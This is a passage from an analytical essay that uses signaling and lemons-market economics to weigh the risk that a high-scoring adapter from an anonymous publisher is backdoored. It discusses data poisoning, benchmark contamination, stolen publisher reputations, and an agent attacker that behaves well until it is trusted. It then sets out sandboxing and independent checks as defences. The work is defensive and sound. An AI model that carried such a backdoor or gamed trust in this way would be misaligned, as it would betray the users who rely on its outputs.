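Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks when an employer can learn something about applicants from their education. In its main example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches level y* and 1 to everyone else.

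The less productive applicants skip the education if 2 − y* < 1, and the more productive ones pay for it if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly. If education costs everybody the same, no level of education separates them.

A benchmark gain can distinguish honest publishers from attackers only if it is harder for attackers to achieve. Attackers need the same data and computing power as anyone else, and they must also add a backdoor, but a small share of poisoned examples can be enough to do so. The backdoor makes the gain much harder to achieve only when it interferes with the task.

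The rewards also differ. In Spence's example, everyone who reaches y* gets the same wage, but a criminal might earn more from one compromised company than a hobbyist gets from a thousand downloads. Attackers could then justify putting more work into raising the score, and gains that take a lot of work would be more common among them. This is a theoretical reason to expect a ratio above 1. The known attackers on public hubs preferred tricks that took little effort, so there is no evidence yet that many attackers behave this way.

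The comparison with education is limited because education in the example only sorts people, whereas five more points on the company's own emails are useful in themselves. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence, 1981) shows that education that teaches something and education that only sorts people can lead to the same pattern of pay, so an observer can't tell them apart from pay alone.

A bigger difference is that Spence's employer finds out how productive people are after hiring them and adjusts the next round of offers, whereas a company may never learn that its adapter has a backdoor. The company could stay confident in high-scoring adapters for years simply because nothing contradicted that confidence.

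### Hidden quality in a market

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) shows how hidden defects can destroy a market. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality but can't see it. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. Buyers value that car at only 0.75p, so nobody trades at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does.

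Adapters on a hub are usually free, so falling prices can't drive honest publishers away, but a lack of users or recognition might. If adopters avoid all publishers they don't know, careful newcomers may stop publishing, and a larger share of the adapters from unknown publishers would then be bad.

Akerlof also assumes that sellers know what they are selling, but a publisher who unknowingly trains on a poisoned dataset does not. For adapters compromised this way, the ratio should be close to 1, since the publisher makes them and decides whether to release them just as an honest publisher would.

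The remedies in Akerlof's paper are guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand works partly because disappointed customers can punish its owner by buying elsewhere. Users have no such way to punish someone who has already abandoned an anonymous account.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested a version of this market on 330 people. Participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and could hand each decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned them 30 coins. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%. Some participants could see each system's advertised accuracy, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones.

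| Bad systems among the ten | Chance that a system with high advertised accuracy was good | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 66.7% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 8.0 (could be chance) |

The middle column follows from Bayes' theorem. Seeing the accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems in all three markets, but the benefit shrank as bad systems became more common.

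By design, every good system in the experiment advertised high accuracy and only a third of the bad ones did, so a high score was always a reason for more trust. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond if attackers reached high scores more often than honest publishers. In that case, a habit of trusting high scores would lead people to the wrong systems.

### Results that are too good

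*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that more agreement can make a conclusion less certain. Its main example is a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. In 1% of cases, the line-up itself is flawed, and witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt.

If the chance of guilt starts at 50%, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise it to about 94%, and no number of unanimous witnesses raises it to 95%. Further agreement lowers it, and with ten unanimous witnesses the paper's formula gives only about 59%. This is because ten witnesses would rarely all pick the suspect in a fair line-up but often would in a biased one.

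A near-perfect benchmark score can be a reason for suspicion. If staff disagree about which emails are urgent, an adapter that hasn't seen their labels shouldn't match every one. A score of 100% on the 500 emails would more likely mean that the labels had leaked.

The argument applies much less well to a five-point gain. A rise from 78% to 83% is ordinary, and many legitimate adapters could produce it. Repeated testing on the same emails doesn't create the paradox either, since the developer already knows the results will agree.

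In the line-up example, a hidden fault is equally common whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so the probability of guilt falls back towards the 50% it started from. It would fall below that only if faulty line-ups were more common for innocent suspects. Similarly, a score that is too good gives the developer reason to disregard the test. It is evidence of an attack only if attackers are more likely than honest publishers to cause the fault, and accidental contamination is common.

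### Conditions that raise suspicion

An unexplained gain deserves the most attention when many people have worked on the same task with the same base model. If 50 documented adapters add between one and three points and a new one adds eight without documentation, an honest explanation is still possible, but P(G | H) is small. The same eight-point gain would be much less surprising on a task nobody has tried.

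An unknown publisher mainly affects the developer's prior estimate of risk. The account behind the email adapter has no reputation to lose, so that estimate should be higher than it would be for a company with customers. The developer can only guess how much higher, because most honest adapters also come from small accounts.

If the gain appears on one public benchmark and nowhere else, the most likely cause is contamination. That is only weak evidence of a backdoor, but it makes the adapter less valuable. If the real benefit is $1,000 instead of $10,000, the company breaks even only at a risk of 0.1%, whether or not the gain changes its estimate of the risk.

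Withheld training data is only weak evidence of an attack. Chen and colleagues found fully public training data for only 11% of the adapters they examined, so about 89% of honest publishers don't supply it. Even if every attacker withheld the data, attackers would be only 1 / 0.89, or about 1.1, times as likely as honest publishers to do so.

Withholding better evidence should lower trust more when the publisher could easily have provided it. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) proves that one more weak success can lower the probability of a hypothesis. In its model, the amount of interest in a hypothesis determines how many weak and strong experiments people run. More weak successes imply more interest, which makes the absence of strong successes harder to explain if the hypothesis is true. Similar reasoning applies to a publisher who posts scores on 12 benchmarks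 but ignores repeated requests for a small, non-confidential dataset. A publisher who posts a single score may not have had time to provide better evidence.

The last warning sign is a benchmark and training data that come from the same source, since whoever made them can plant a shared clue in both. This alone is weak evidence, because many respectable benchmarks come with their own training set. Benchmark makers and model developers can also have ties without any manipulation. Wu and colleagues mention that Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding of its FrontierMath benchmark only after OpenAI had announced results on it. The obvious remedy is to test on data from an unconnected source, such as the developer's own emails.

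Multiplying together a ratio for each condition would be wrong, because the conditions can share a cause. Anonymous publishers, for example, often withhold data and leave gains unexplained because they are hobbyists who didn't write much. Five ratios of 3 multiply to 243, but if the conditions usually occur together, the combined evidence may be hardly stronger than the evidence from one.

### Honest newcomers

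In the worked example, a developer who rejects every adapter with an unexplained gain turns away about 55 uncompromised adapters for each compromised one. The publishers of the uncompromised adapters did nothing wrong, and some did better work than anyone else.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe the same problem in online communities. When people can easily take a new name, a wrongdoer can always return as a newcomer. Communities can still sustain a lot of cooperation through a convention that newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Honest newcomers are then treated poorly too, because others can discard their identities.

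A hub can reduce this unfairness by giving newcomers a quick way to earn trust. If a publisher releases the data and script for a small adapter, others can reproduce the gain within hours, and a good result then helps as much as a famous name. Developers can also try a newcomer's work where a failure would do little harm. Neither option fully helps a publisher who trained on confidential emails, and who will still lose some users unfairly.

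### Numbers that nobody knows

Nobody has measured the ratio or the prior behind the 1.8%, but the developer can work with an upper limit on the ratio. Since P(G | C) can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1 / P(G | H). The developer can estimate P(G | H) by testing other adapters for the same task, most of which are probably honest. If one in five of them reaches the gain, the ratio is at most 5. With a prior of 1 in 1,000, the risk is then below 0.5%, and adopting the adapter is still worthwhile.

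The prior is harder to estimate and matters more. This table keeps the ratio at 18 and the stakes unchanged.

| Prior risk | Risk after the gain | Value of adopting at the prior | Value after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | $9,990 | $9,820 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | $9,900 | $8,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | $9,000 | −$7,700 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | $0 | −$143,800 |

The gain reverses the decision only for priors between about 1 in 1,800 and 1 in 100. Below that range the developer should still adopt after seeing the gain, and above it adoption was already a bad choice. Researchers have yet to confirm a backdoored adapter in the wild, so the true figure could be well below 1 in 1,800, in which case an ordinary developer can mostly ignore the argument. It still matters to a hospital or bank with more to lose, because a loss of $100 million would make adoption a bad choice even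 in the first row.

Attackers could also respond to the rule by offering smaller gains. This would help them avoid suspicion, but they would lose much of their advantage, because users have no strong reason to choose an attacker's adapter when many honest publishers offer the same gain.

### Bought and stolen reputations

If adopters are less careful with established publishers, attackers have a reason to become one, as Jia Tan did with xz Utils, or to steal an account. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) studies this problem in networks of AI agents that learn which neighbours to trust. When the agents stopped updating their trust scores after a warm-up phase, an attacker that had answered correctly during that phase then did far more damage than if the agents had used no trust scores. Continuing to update the scores restored much of the protection.

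The same remedy partly works for adapters. A developer can trust an exact file instead of an account, and repeat the tests for every new version. An attestation can help detect a stolen account if the thief doesn't also have the owner's signing key. Neither measure helps much against an owner who was malicious from the start, but few attackers are likely to spend years building a good record.

### Limiting the loss when doubt remains

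The developer can also reduce the $1,000,000 instead of the 1.8%. Code hidden in an adapter file can run as soon as someone loads the file, so the first load should happen on an isolated machine with no passwords, customer data or internet connection. According to Edelman, SiteAdvisor similarly installed each unknown program on a separate virtual computer, a simulated machine inside a real one, and then scanned for spyware.

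Permissions limit what the model can do once it is in use. An email sorter needs to read a message and return one of a few urgency labels, but it doesn't need to send email, open links or run commands.

Isolation does little to stop people from acting on a model's wrong answers. A backdoored email sorter in a sealed environment can still mark a supplier's emails as not urgent, and a coding assistant can still write an insecure program that people take out of the sandbox as ordinary work. The company needs a check for these risks that doesn't depend on the adapter. Someone could skim the "not urgent" folder each evening, or a second model from an unrelated publisher could sort the same emails and flag disagreements.

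Suppose these measures cost $3,000 and reduce the worst loss to $100,000. At a risk of 1.8%, the expected loss falls from about $17,700 to $1,770, and adoption is worth about $5,200 even though the developer knows no more about the publisher. If the safeguards cost more than about $8,200, they would outweigh the remaining gain, and the company would do better to keep the original model.
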